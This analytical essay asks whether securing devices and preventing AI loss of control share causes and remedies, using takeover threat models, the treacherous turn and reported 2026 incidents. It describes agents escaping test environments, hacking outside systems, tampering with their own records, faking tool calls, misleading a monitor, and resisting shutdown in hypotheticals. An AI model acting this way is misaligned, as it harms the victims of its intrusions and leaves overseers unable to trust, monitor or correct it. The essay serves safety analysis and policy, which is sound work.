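How much insecure devices would help an advanced AI take power depends partly on how widely people use AI. Karnofsky describes a future in which people have built huge numbers of AI systems and use them throughout the economy. Those systems would have money, servers and perhaps robots from the start, so hijacked devices would be only one of several resources available to them. He also describes a future in which people deliberately keep the number of AI systems small. A single system would then have to break into enough servers to make its first few copies, so weak security would be much closer to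 a requirement.

Breaching security is also close to a required step for the military agents that concern Dubber and Lazar. They worry mainly that states will build such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, release them before testing them properly, and then be unable to stop them. Such an agent would already have a harmful goal and would pursue it by breaking into networks, so persuasion or an honest income could hardly replace hacking. Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders might not notice the agent copying itself, despite its size, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without timely detection. They acknowledge that there was no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and that deciding how to carry out the final attack remained the weakest of the necessary abilities.

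The shared-route argument is therefore strongest for the servers that AI systems run on or could copy themselves to, and for infrastructure an agent might attack directly. It is weak for televisions and home cameras, but people like Aisuru's operators are already using those devices, which is a reason to secure them.

### A cyberattack as the trigger

Insecure machines could also contribute to a loss of control even if no AI system hacks them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) suggests that training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well because this earns them more responsibility. Society could come to depend on these systems so heavily that it couldn't recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at once.

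In his account, such a failure would probably begin with a shock like a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail because they met conditions unlike those in their training. Their failures would make conditions stranger for other systems, which would then fail too, and frightened people would make mistakes. Systems that seek influence would stop cooperating because they would now gain more from controlling what came next than from pleasing their owners. The destruction might at first look like any other breakdown, but it would leave people with powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

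A cyberattacker who wants only a ransom could also affect systems that nobody hacked. For example, an attack might disconnect dozens of power stations and create a pattern unlike any the dispatch software had handled before. The software could then make odd decisions that disrupt the automated factories and hospitals that rely on the grid.

Software failures have already spread widely in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment lists cases from 2017 to 2021 in which one faulty piece of hardware or software endangered critical systems worldwide. Two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, together did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. Dubber and Lazar note that each was only a few hundred kilobytes long and couldn't adapt to what it encountered. These cases show that many organisations can fail together because they use the same component. They are much weaker evidence for the later part of Christiano's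 account, in which AI systems take advantage of the failure.

Better device security would remove only one of the triggers, since an earthquake or a war could start the same sequence. The sequence requires society to depend on automated systems that fail together. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and expensive effort to reduce that dependence. Security would still help if cyberattacks were much more frequent than the other shocks, or if attackers could time their attacks for when society was weakest.

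The most influential AI systems might not welcome a collapse, and might do more than anyone to prevent one, because they would have the most to lose. But if they expected people to take back that influence eventually, a crisis could look like their best opportunity. In a comment on his essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe.

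### People who take power through automated forces

A country's own leaders could also seize the machines. Coups usually depend on the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If machines did most of the work of these soldiers and officials, a few people who controlled the machines might be enough to carry out a coup.

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that soldiers and officials rely on machines that will later obey somebody else. Or a few officials in a government or an AI project could have exclusive access to far superior abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and colleagues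 consider the risk of such coups comparable in importance to an AI takeover but much more neglected, and say the two have quite similar threat models.

Exclusive access to hacking fits the shared-route argument well, because secure drones and command networks would be harder for plotters to seize. Secret loyalties fit it less well. They work like backdoors in a model, but the person who planted one might be the system's developer or its lawful commander. Encrypted channels and signed updates keep strangers out, but they would also protect plotters who held the keys. If a parliament tried to halt the drones, its stop command might no longer have a valid signature.

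Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The benefit of using several providers depends on how many of them plotters would need to compromise to carry out a coup. Suppose plotters have a 0.5 chance of gaining hidden control over any one provider's machines. If an army used three providers and the plotters needed all of them, their chance would fall to 0.125. If they needed two, it would still be 0.5. If the machines from any one provider were enough to seize the capital, their chance would rise to 0.875. An army would therefore have to divide its forces so that no single provider's machines could defeat the rest.

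A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted one would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI to take over the country, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI was misaligned, the plotters would already have given it command of their drones, so it wouldn't have to break into them.

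## What today's failures can and cannot tell us about later ones

No AI system has yet taken over a country, so anyone judging that danger has to reason from smaller failures. The shared-evidence claim is that small failures reveal the weaknesses that would produce large ones. If it is right, a botnet of televisions or an AI agent that strays outside a test shows people those weaknesses early, while the harm is still small. If it is wrong, a long run of contained failures could make people overconfident.

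### Learning from near misses

If the pharmacy's robot crosses the railway and no train comes, the manager learns something about its planner without an accident. She can then build the ban on crossings into the motor controller before a crossing causes one.

Airlines learned to share warnings about near misses after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost done the same thing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than the FAA because the FAA can suspend their licences.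 The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly.

Learning from near misses works only if the near miss and the disaster have the same cause, people report honestly, and there is time to correct the fault. At Dulles the cause was the same, and six weeks was probably long enough to warn every airline, but United never shared the report outside the company.

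A company can also study the wrong failures. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were acceptably safe. But the explosion happened after a tower overfilled with fuel, which boots and handrails don't prevent. Small accidents such as slips and falls had different causes, so BP could learn very little about the risk of an explosion from having fewer of them.

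Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker before they tell the public. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, applies this reasoning to the AI incidents of summer 2026. It argues that the tests exposed weak containment and access controls before criminals could widely adopt similar techniques. This view is reasonable for networks, though Forescout sells network security. It applies to much more capable AI systems only to the extent that their failures have similar causes, are reported in similar ways, and leave similar time for correction.

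### Honest reports that were still wrong

James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), commended OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing accounts of incidents they could easily have kept to themselves. He found the accounts plausible but said outsiders couldn't fully verify them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University wanted OpenAI to share far more detail so that others could learn from it, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report the following month.

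Anthropic published two conflicting reports, which makes them a good test of how much an honest account can settle. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three incidents across six evaluation runs and mainly blamed the misunderstanding that had led the models to treat real systems as a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was real.

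In September, Anthropic revised much of this. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. The company also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package, from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop now looked like luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

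The misunderstanding about internet access therefore explains less of the models' behaviour than it first seemed to. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less flattering account of its own work, and it has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation. But a reader who trusted the July report would have believed for weeks that the models had mostly made an innocent mistake. Researchers have to work out by experiment what a language model was trying to do, whereas pilots who report to NASA can say so themselves. Anthropic says that its staff sometimes disagreed about the results of these experiments.

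The time available to correct a failure is also shorter than the reports suggest, because much of it passes before anyone notices the problem, as happened in many of the 2026 cases. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the intrusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI laboratory. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could already do.

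The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, its highest rate so far, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the increase may come from wider use of agents and closer attention from journalists, so the count is a poor measure of how dangerous each agent is.

So far, developers have had time to make corrections. Anthropic simulated the malicious-package scenario, using an exercise that the model couldn't solve within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models' rates are still high, though the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

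### Behaving well until misbehaviour would succeed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known reason to expect later failures to differ from today's, which he called the "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI system has aims that its developers would reject. While it is weak, it has a reason to cooperate, because the developers would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. A system with acceptable aims would cooperate too, so the developers can't tell the two apart by their good behavior. Once the first system is too strong for anyone to stop, its reason to cooperate disappears.

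Bostrom's story begins with the kind of failure that device security deals with. Driverless vehicles crash and military drones fire on civilians, and people notice that smarter systems have fewer of these accidents. They conclude, from a large amount of real data, that greater intelligence makes AI safer. This is true of every system they have observed, but it is false of the dangerous system they build later. The lesson they drew from small failures gives them the confidence to build and release it.

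How much a clean test result should reassure a developer depends on whether the system can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system would act against people if it could. If testing would expose such a system nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the system would always recognise the test and behave well, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developer runs.

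The incidents of 2026 are not examples of a treacherous turn, and in one respect they show the opposite pattern. A treacherous system would behave better when it thought it was being tested, but in Anthropic's simulated scenario, models did severe harm only in runs where their written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

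However, some of the abilities that a treacherous system would need have begun to appear. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's reasoning included, and about 50% with the reasoning removed. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor, much as deliberate deception would have. This was probably not deliberate, because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence.

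Other agents did try to hide their actions. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that about one in five of the OpenAI agents investigated how to tamper with their own records, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked tool calls. The agents spent days disguising how they had obtained their answers because they had wrongly concluded that the grader would check their method. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone noticed its malicious code.

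These agents hid particular acts to complete a task. Bostrom's argument depends on a system that keeps the same unwanted aim through many tests and waits for an opportunity, and nothing in the 2026 record shows a system doing this. But a system that did it successfully would show no sign of it, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that no such system exists.

Critics can fairly complain that an argument is hard to test if good behaviour counts neither for nor against it. But researchers can also rerun a model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did, or check whether its statements match its internal activity. Anthropic found weak evidence of a mismatch in some cases when it studied Mythos 5 this way. Better methods of this kind would weaken the argument considerably, because a system would then have to hide its aims from people who could partly see them.

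### When one failure could be the last

Security engineers expect some attacks to succeed. After a break-in, a company closes the hole, replaces the stolen keys and carries on, usually better protected than before. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, accept this model for narrow AI systems, whose failures they consider about as serious as ordinary security failures. But they argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system might cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. While cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, AI safety would have to prevent them all, which they consider impossible because every security system eventually fails.

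Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and faces 1,000 of them. On average one attempt succeeds, which would be an excellent result for a company that can repair the damage. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the damage from one success could not be repaired, the same defence would more likely than not end in disaster. Lowering the chance to 1% would require a defence that fails about once in 100,000 attempts, and the defenders would have to build it without having seen the failure they most needed to prevent.

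This argument's weak point is that it treats getting past a safety mechanism as the catastrophe itself. OpenAI's agents got past their isolation, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they did not copy themselves out of the company's infrastructure. Their weights stayed on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) says that AI systems have already broken out of containment and into other people's systems, but that a full escape is still hypothetical. ITWeb adds that OpenAI's agents did not earn money or buy computing power, both of which an agent would need to do to support itself.

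If a catastrophe takes several failures in a row, people can learn from the earlier ones, and the defence doesn't have to be perfect at every point. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged the agents six days after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The agents spent those days working on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a more capable system might have completed the remaining steps in that time. The one-failure argument is therefore too strong for the systems of 2026, but it becomes more plausible as the time between the first failure and the last gets shorter.

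### Defences that have only met human attackers

Most device security has worked against human attackers, who get bored, need to be paid and worry about prison. A defence can survive for years because breaking it would take a skilled person several tedious weeks. Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one of them the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach the one in its exercise. In another, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package. It looked for a free phone number to register with, tried several ways to get money to pay for a number, and then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. A human attacker could do all of that, but many would have given up.

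Nobody yet knows how much harder a stronger system would be to stop. Anthropic checked whether the automatic filter in its coding product would have blocked the attacks, and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of reruns, the model often tried to get round the blocks, but it made only fairly simple changes and ran into more blocks, so Anthropic believes the filter would largely have worked. The filter would have blocked only 7% of the other research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise. The two models were about equally capable, so a defence that works against one model may fail against another that is no more capable.

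The result of a security test carries over to stronger attackers much better when the tester gets in than when the tester doesn't. If a hired tester can get into the pharmacy's command channel with a factory password, so can any more capable AI system. If the tester can't get in, the pharmacy knows only that this person didn't manage it that week. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, which ordinary testers routinely look for. Later systems will be able to use the same weaknesses for as long as they remain.

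How well isolation works depends much less on the attacker's skill, because anyone would struggle to attack a stranger's website from a test computer with no internet connection.

### The case for expecting gradual warning

By contrast, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people could shape. In a later interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expected AI's large effects to take decades, because organisations must overcome many obstacles before they can use a new capability well.

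Slow adoption would leave more time to learn from small failures. It would also favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, over trying to prevent every one. Cotra and Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan argued that society needs to build an "immune system" by dealing with weak versions of a problem first. If people rely on keeping dangerous models locked away and that fails, he argued, the first model to spread will be a very strong one. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and design safety measures that don't depend on preventing this.

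Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, doubted two parts of this. Defenders might want to use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, but if all the systems were misaligned, they might work together against human control. Companies might also use AI mainly to develop better AI, so that most of its effects on the outside world would arrive late and close together. An average across the whole economy wouldn't reveal that, because a disaster could begin at one company when hospitals and law firms hadn't yet decided whether to buy AI software.

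Narayanan accepted that transparency about how AI companies used their own systems could test Cotra's worry. He said he would substantially change his views if it showed that systems at those companies were running teams and moving significant sums of money. He also admitted that gradual progress is partly a choice, since people get early warnings only if they measure the right things.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the 2026 incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) assess what they got right and wrong. They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular skills, including hacking. In 2025 Narayanan thought cybersecurity was "in a pretty good place" and said a shift in favour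 of attackers would change his mind about dangerous capability levels. He and Kapoor now consider such a shift plausible, though not certain, and think there is enough evidence to justify urgent action.

They still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, which concerns how quickly danger grows, not whether device security and loss of control are the same problem. They think the incidents support it because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They treat the incidents as mainly a security problem, and would spend additional money on controlling agents before spending it on alignment.

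The point about timing is good evidence against the idea that the first dangerous agent would arrive without any warning. The point about hiding is weaker, because an agent that hid well would not be on the list.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the expectation that adoption will be slow and the idea that control can be sufficient without alignment. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. The objection seems right in one respect, which is that gradual improvement can still produce a sudden first success, as when a burglar whose skill improves a little every month opens a particular safe for the first time.

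Stuart Russell and Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as "normal technology", disagree less than it seems about loss of control. Russell said in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, and Kapoor and Narayanan also call these events loss-of-control incidents. According to Hindustan Times, Russell said that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents and that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents compromised "parts" of its internal research infrastructure, which is compatible with Russell's account but doesn't establish how much OpenAI lost.

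Russell was mostly asking how people could keep power forever over systems far more capable than they are. The incidents so far show that companies can lose control temporarily. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment, methods of control can keep up. A few months of incidents involving much weaker systems can't show whether they are right.

### Six runs in 141,006

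The six runs in Anthropic's July report were among 141,006 that the company reviewed, or about 43 per million. A single badly configured exercise produced four of the six, so they were not really independent. If they had been, the true rate for those evaluations could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 93 per million.

None of the runs led to an irrecoverable loss of control, in the sense that people could never have regained it. Statisticians have a simple method, the rule of three, for events that have not happened yet. If the chance of an event is *p* in each run, the chance of *n* runs without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is approximately 3/*n*. For 141,006 runs, that is about 21 per million, or one in 47,000. (Three incidents divided by 141,006 gives the same figure, but only by coincidence.)

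Even if one accepts the bound of 21 irrecoverable losses per million runs, it is not very reassuring. At that rate, another 141,006 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one such loss. A developer would need three billion runs without such a loss to bring the bound down to one in a billion.

The rate of 43 per million also depends heavily on the denominator, as the table shows. The rows count somewhat different kinds of harm.

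| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 43 |
| Anthropic's wider search in September, including many non-cybersecurity transcripts | 7 of about 481 million | 0.015 |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests with the internet open | 10 of 122 | 82,000 |
| Anthropic's simulated scenario, Mythos 5 only | 82% | 820,000 |

The rates probably differ mostly because of how often the models had a target within reach, real or simulated. To predict how often its agents will cause harm, a company would need to know how often they will be in such a situation, and Anthropic says it doesn't know this for its own scenario.

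Neither 43 nor 21 per million applies to more capable systems. The rule of three works only if every run has the same chance of disaster, and a new model may have a different one. In Anthropic's simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 22% of runs, Mythos 5 in 82% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%, so the next model's rate couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from earlier ones. The number of models tested may also matter more than the number of runs. Suppose each model either has a disastrous tendency or doesn't. If a developer tested ten models and none showed the tendency, the upper 95% bound on the chance that a model has it would be about 26%, however many times each model had run.

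Both figures rise if some cases go undetected. If reviewers find only half of the harmful runs, the 43 per million becomes about 85. For an event that nobody has found, dividing the upper bound by the chance of detection corrects for missed cases. With a 50% chance of noticing an escaped copy that is hiding, the bound rises from 21 per million to 43, and with a 1% chance it rises to about 2,100. Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four, even though no model was trying to hide from it.

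Deliberate concealment makes a clean record even less informative, because the chance of detection then depends on the system under study. A capable system trying to stay hidden would be hardest to detect in the runs that mattered most. Once the chance of detection falls below one in 47,000, the upper bound reaches 100% and the clean record provides no useful information.

### Which findings should change a reader's mind

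The best evidence that later failures could resemble today's comes from experiments on their causes. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy technical steps so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. Eight of its production models never carried out the attack. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Because the comparison included models without that training, it supports the view that careless training can produce this behaviour. Developers of more capable systems could make the same mistake as long as they train models in a similar way.

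The history of Mythos 5 is also evidence that later failures resemble earlier ones. Before releasing it, Anthropic dropped a few training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The company now calls this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for slanting evidence in favour of its preferred course of action, compared with about 2.8 for a version trained with more such exercises. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models, so it could have expected this kind of problem, but not how serious it would become. It got no warning from its tests before release.

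Low incident rates, the lack of an irrecoverable case and the clumsiness of the agents that tried to cover their tracks should not make a reader more confident that later failures will resemble today's. Botnets of cameras and televisions show that owners leave devices open for years, but a camera that joined Mirai is weak evidence of what an advanced AI would attempt.

The improvement in newer models is harder to judge. In one set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its test environment 59% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Better training could explain the difference, and Anthropic has some evidence that it does, but greater skill at recognising tests could produce the same result. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and badly when it had good reason to think nobody was watching, would be much stronger evidence of a break between today's failures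 and later ones than anything in the 2026 record.

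## Protective measures that serve both aims, and those that conflict

An operator can limit what a newer model is able to do even without knowing whether the model has improved or has only become better at spotting tests. In 2026 governments published two long lists of such limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May, is joint guidance from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) for organisations that build or use AI agents. The other list is the ten practices in the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

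The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage AI agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes, not separately. In effect, they have adopted the continuity claim about remedies as policy. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent dispatch a country's electricity.

The table compares seven common measures.

| Measure | Against an intruder | Against an uninstructed agent | Against gradual delegation |
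|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what a stolen account can do | Limits what the agent can do | Little, since managers can widen permissions |
| Network separation | Stops a break-in from spreading | Keeps the agent away from other systems | Nothing |
| Patching | Closes known flaws | Closes the same flaws | Nothing |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Show what the intruder did | Show what the agent did | Can show how seldom people step in |
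| Incident reporting | Warns other targets | Warns others who run similar agents | Little, since there is no incident to report |
| Manual fallback | Keeps the service going during an attack | Makes it affordable to switch the agent off | Keeps people able to take over |
| Stop command | Halts hijacked machines, unless the intruder controls it | Halts the agent, unless the agent can interfere | Helps only if people can do without the system |

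### Limiting what an account or an agent can reach

Least privilege restricts both thieves and misbehaving agents. Requiring a person to approve each large deletion would have stopped the agent that wiped PocketOS's database, as well as a thief using the agent's account. The Five Eyes agencies recommend this kind of approval for deleting critical records, and temporary credentials for other high-impact actions.

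Permissions tend to grow, though. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker then gets into a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

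Least privilege cannot remove dangerous permissions that a job requires. Dispatch software, for example, must be able to start and stop power stations. The measure also does little about gradual delegation, because managers are entitled to widen the software's permissions. An expiry date on each permission would at least make the manager decide again, although a busy manager might renew it without much thought.

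Network separation limits where an intruder or an agent can go next. The National Law Review reports that the October practices ask operators to let agents connect only to addresses on a strict list, through a monitored gateway, and to use computers that they discard after one task. But an agent can often act beyond the computer it runs on. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that an agent with access to many tools and online services might keep operating after its operator had isolated its machine, according to ExecutiveGov. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar says that killing a program doesn't cancel its access tokens, the digital passes that let it use online services. The October practices tell an AI laboratory to revoke the credentials it controls, so the company that the agent broke into has to find and cancel the rest.

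Patching, the repair of known software flaws, is equally useful against human attackers and an AI that has escaped control. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an August warning that attackers were scouting Siemens industrial controllers with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies that issued the warning advised owners to install patches and, where possible, to take the controllers off the internet. Both steps would also obstruct an AI agent looking for a way in. However, taking a controller offline makes it harder to patch, because it can no longer download patches and someone has to bring them to it.

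An agent can also prevent security patches from being installed. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximize a system's uptime. It might turn off security updates because they require a restart. This would leave old flaws open to outside attackers, although no outsider had caused the problem.

Neither separation nor patching helps the control room whose engineers have retired.

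### Records and reports

In another of the Five Eyes examples, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent has permission to change files across the company's devices, so it does both. The agencies would keep agents from writing to logs and require a person to approve any request to delete them. The same protection would have blocked the OpenAI agents that looked into tampering with their own records.

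A log can prevent harm only if somebody reads it in time. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce huge, repetitive logs and can act faster than people can monitor them. MeriTalk reports a similar warning from NIST's workshop, that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Operators therefore need automatic monitors, which an agent might attack. The October practices call for treating whatever an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it, and for checks by models from a different family, which are less likely to share the agent's faults.

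The TechRadar article recommends relying on records that the receiving system makes. If the pharmacy's planner reports that it never unlocked the lid, the lock's log can show otherwise. The article criticizes the October practices for recommending monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the computer and the network, but not accounts and tokens, where an outside victim would see the agent.

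Logs could also help a little with gradual delegation if they covered people's work as well as the software's. The grid operator could count the months since each engineer last ran dispatch by hand. If that number kept rising, managers could see years before an emergency that engineers were getting out of practice, though they would still have to pay for practice sessions.

Incident reports let other people learn from a failure. Under the October practices, a laboratory should notify every organisation whose systems its agent broke into, including those that were only stepping stones. It should also consider telling NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the break-in. A report that an agent used a certain flaw helps readers fix it, and if the report adds that the agent was trying to work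 out how its test was scored, other developers can look for the same tendency in their own models.

Reporting depends on somebody recognising an incident, but gradual delegation may never produce one. If the grid operator held a drill and its engineers couldn't run dispatch by hand, that would be a valuable warning, but it probably wouldn't count as a near miss under the October definition, because no agent would have come close to doing anything uninstructed.

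### Being able to do without the system

Manual fallback is the only one of the seven measures that directly addresses gradual delegation. It also helps with the other two problems. A water company that can open its valves by hand can keep supplying customers while it removes an intruder or switches off an agent that has begun to behave strangely. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend keeping the ability to return an agent to an earlier version known to be safe.

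Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this reasoning to whole countries. If an AI system were spreading out of control, governments might have to shut down data centres, then networks, and in the worst case power and factories. These shutdowns could themselves do terrible harm, because food and medicine supplies depend on the same infrastructure. Gruetzemacher argues that a shutdown should prevent at least as much damage as it causes. He therefore recommends resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if their citizens can survive it.

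Suppose, using invented figures, that ministers see a 10% chance that a spreading AI system will do $1 trillion of damage, and that cutting the networks would certainly prevent it. Cutting them would then prevent an expected $100 billion of damage. If the cut would itself do $150 billion of damage because warehouses and pharmacies can't work offline, the ministers have good reason to wait. If food stocks and paper procedures reduced that damage to $50 billion, they would have good reason to cut the networks, even though the evidence about the AI is the same.

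Food stocks and backup power are also useful in floods and wars, which is one of the better arguments for spending money on them before anyone has settled how likely a loss of control is. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophe but that no state has acted on their findings.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that resilience could deter a hostile AI by making the threat of a shutdown more credible. This claim is much more speculative. A system that expected people to shut it down or replace it might hide better or act sooner, and he accepts that a system facing replacement might take large risks.

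His framework does not account for gradual delegation. He divides recoverable losses of control into adversarial ones, in which a system works against people, and accidental ones, which include overdependence. For accidental losses he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. A circuit-breaker suits trading programs that drive prices down by reacting to one another. It would be a poor remedy for operators who can no longer run a power grid without software, because cutting off the software would cause a blackout.

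### What the system is trying to do

None of the seven measures changes a system's goals. The grid software that kept its skip rate low in ways that hurt customers would pass every check in the table. NIST's workshop report acknowledges that a technically secure system can still cause harm, according to MeriTalk, and NIST is considering separate guidance for harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

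The pharmacy can't keep its planner out the way a shop keeps out burglars, because it bought the planner to make decisions. So although locks work quite well without changing what burglars want, that doesn't show that similar measures would work as well on the planner.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes a separate set of NIST principles that reflect this division by separating what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. A ban enforced this way works regardless of the agent's goals, but it covers only actions that someone thought to ban.

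The Five Eyes guidance includes some advice about agents' aims. It tells developers to test for agents that exploit loopholes in their goals, and operators to compare an agent's current objectives with the approved ones. The testing is alignment work, although it appears in a security document. The comparison would catch an agent whose written goal had changed, but probably not one that had learned during training to pursue a slightly different goal from the one in its instructions.

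### The bus that its maker could stop

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, took two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them, and had experts examine their connections. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong, the Chinese maker of one of the buses, could reach that bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network. Yutong used this access to update software and diagnose faults, but in theory it could also stop the bus or make it unusable.

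Nobody could drive the bus remotely, and its cameras were offline, according to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* notes that Ruter did not report any sign that Yutong had tried to interfere.

Yutong disputes the finding. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* adds that the company calls a remote shutdown technically impossible. It also points to a September 2026 audit for the Danish operator Movia, in which Yutong scored top marks on several benchmarks. The audit is reassuring about how carefully Yutong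 manages its updates. But Ruter was describing what the connection would permit, and someone who stole Yutong's access wouldn't have to follow the company's practices.

Ruter and Movia have both stressed that the problem isn't limited to Chinese buses. Some makers sell remote stopping as a safety feature. OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* mentions General Motors' OnStar service, which can prevent a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed while the brakes and steering still work.

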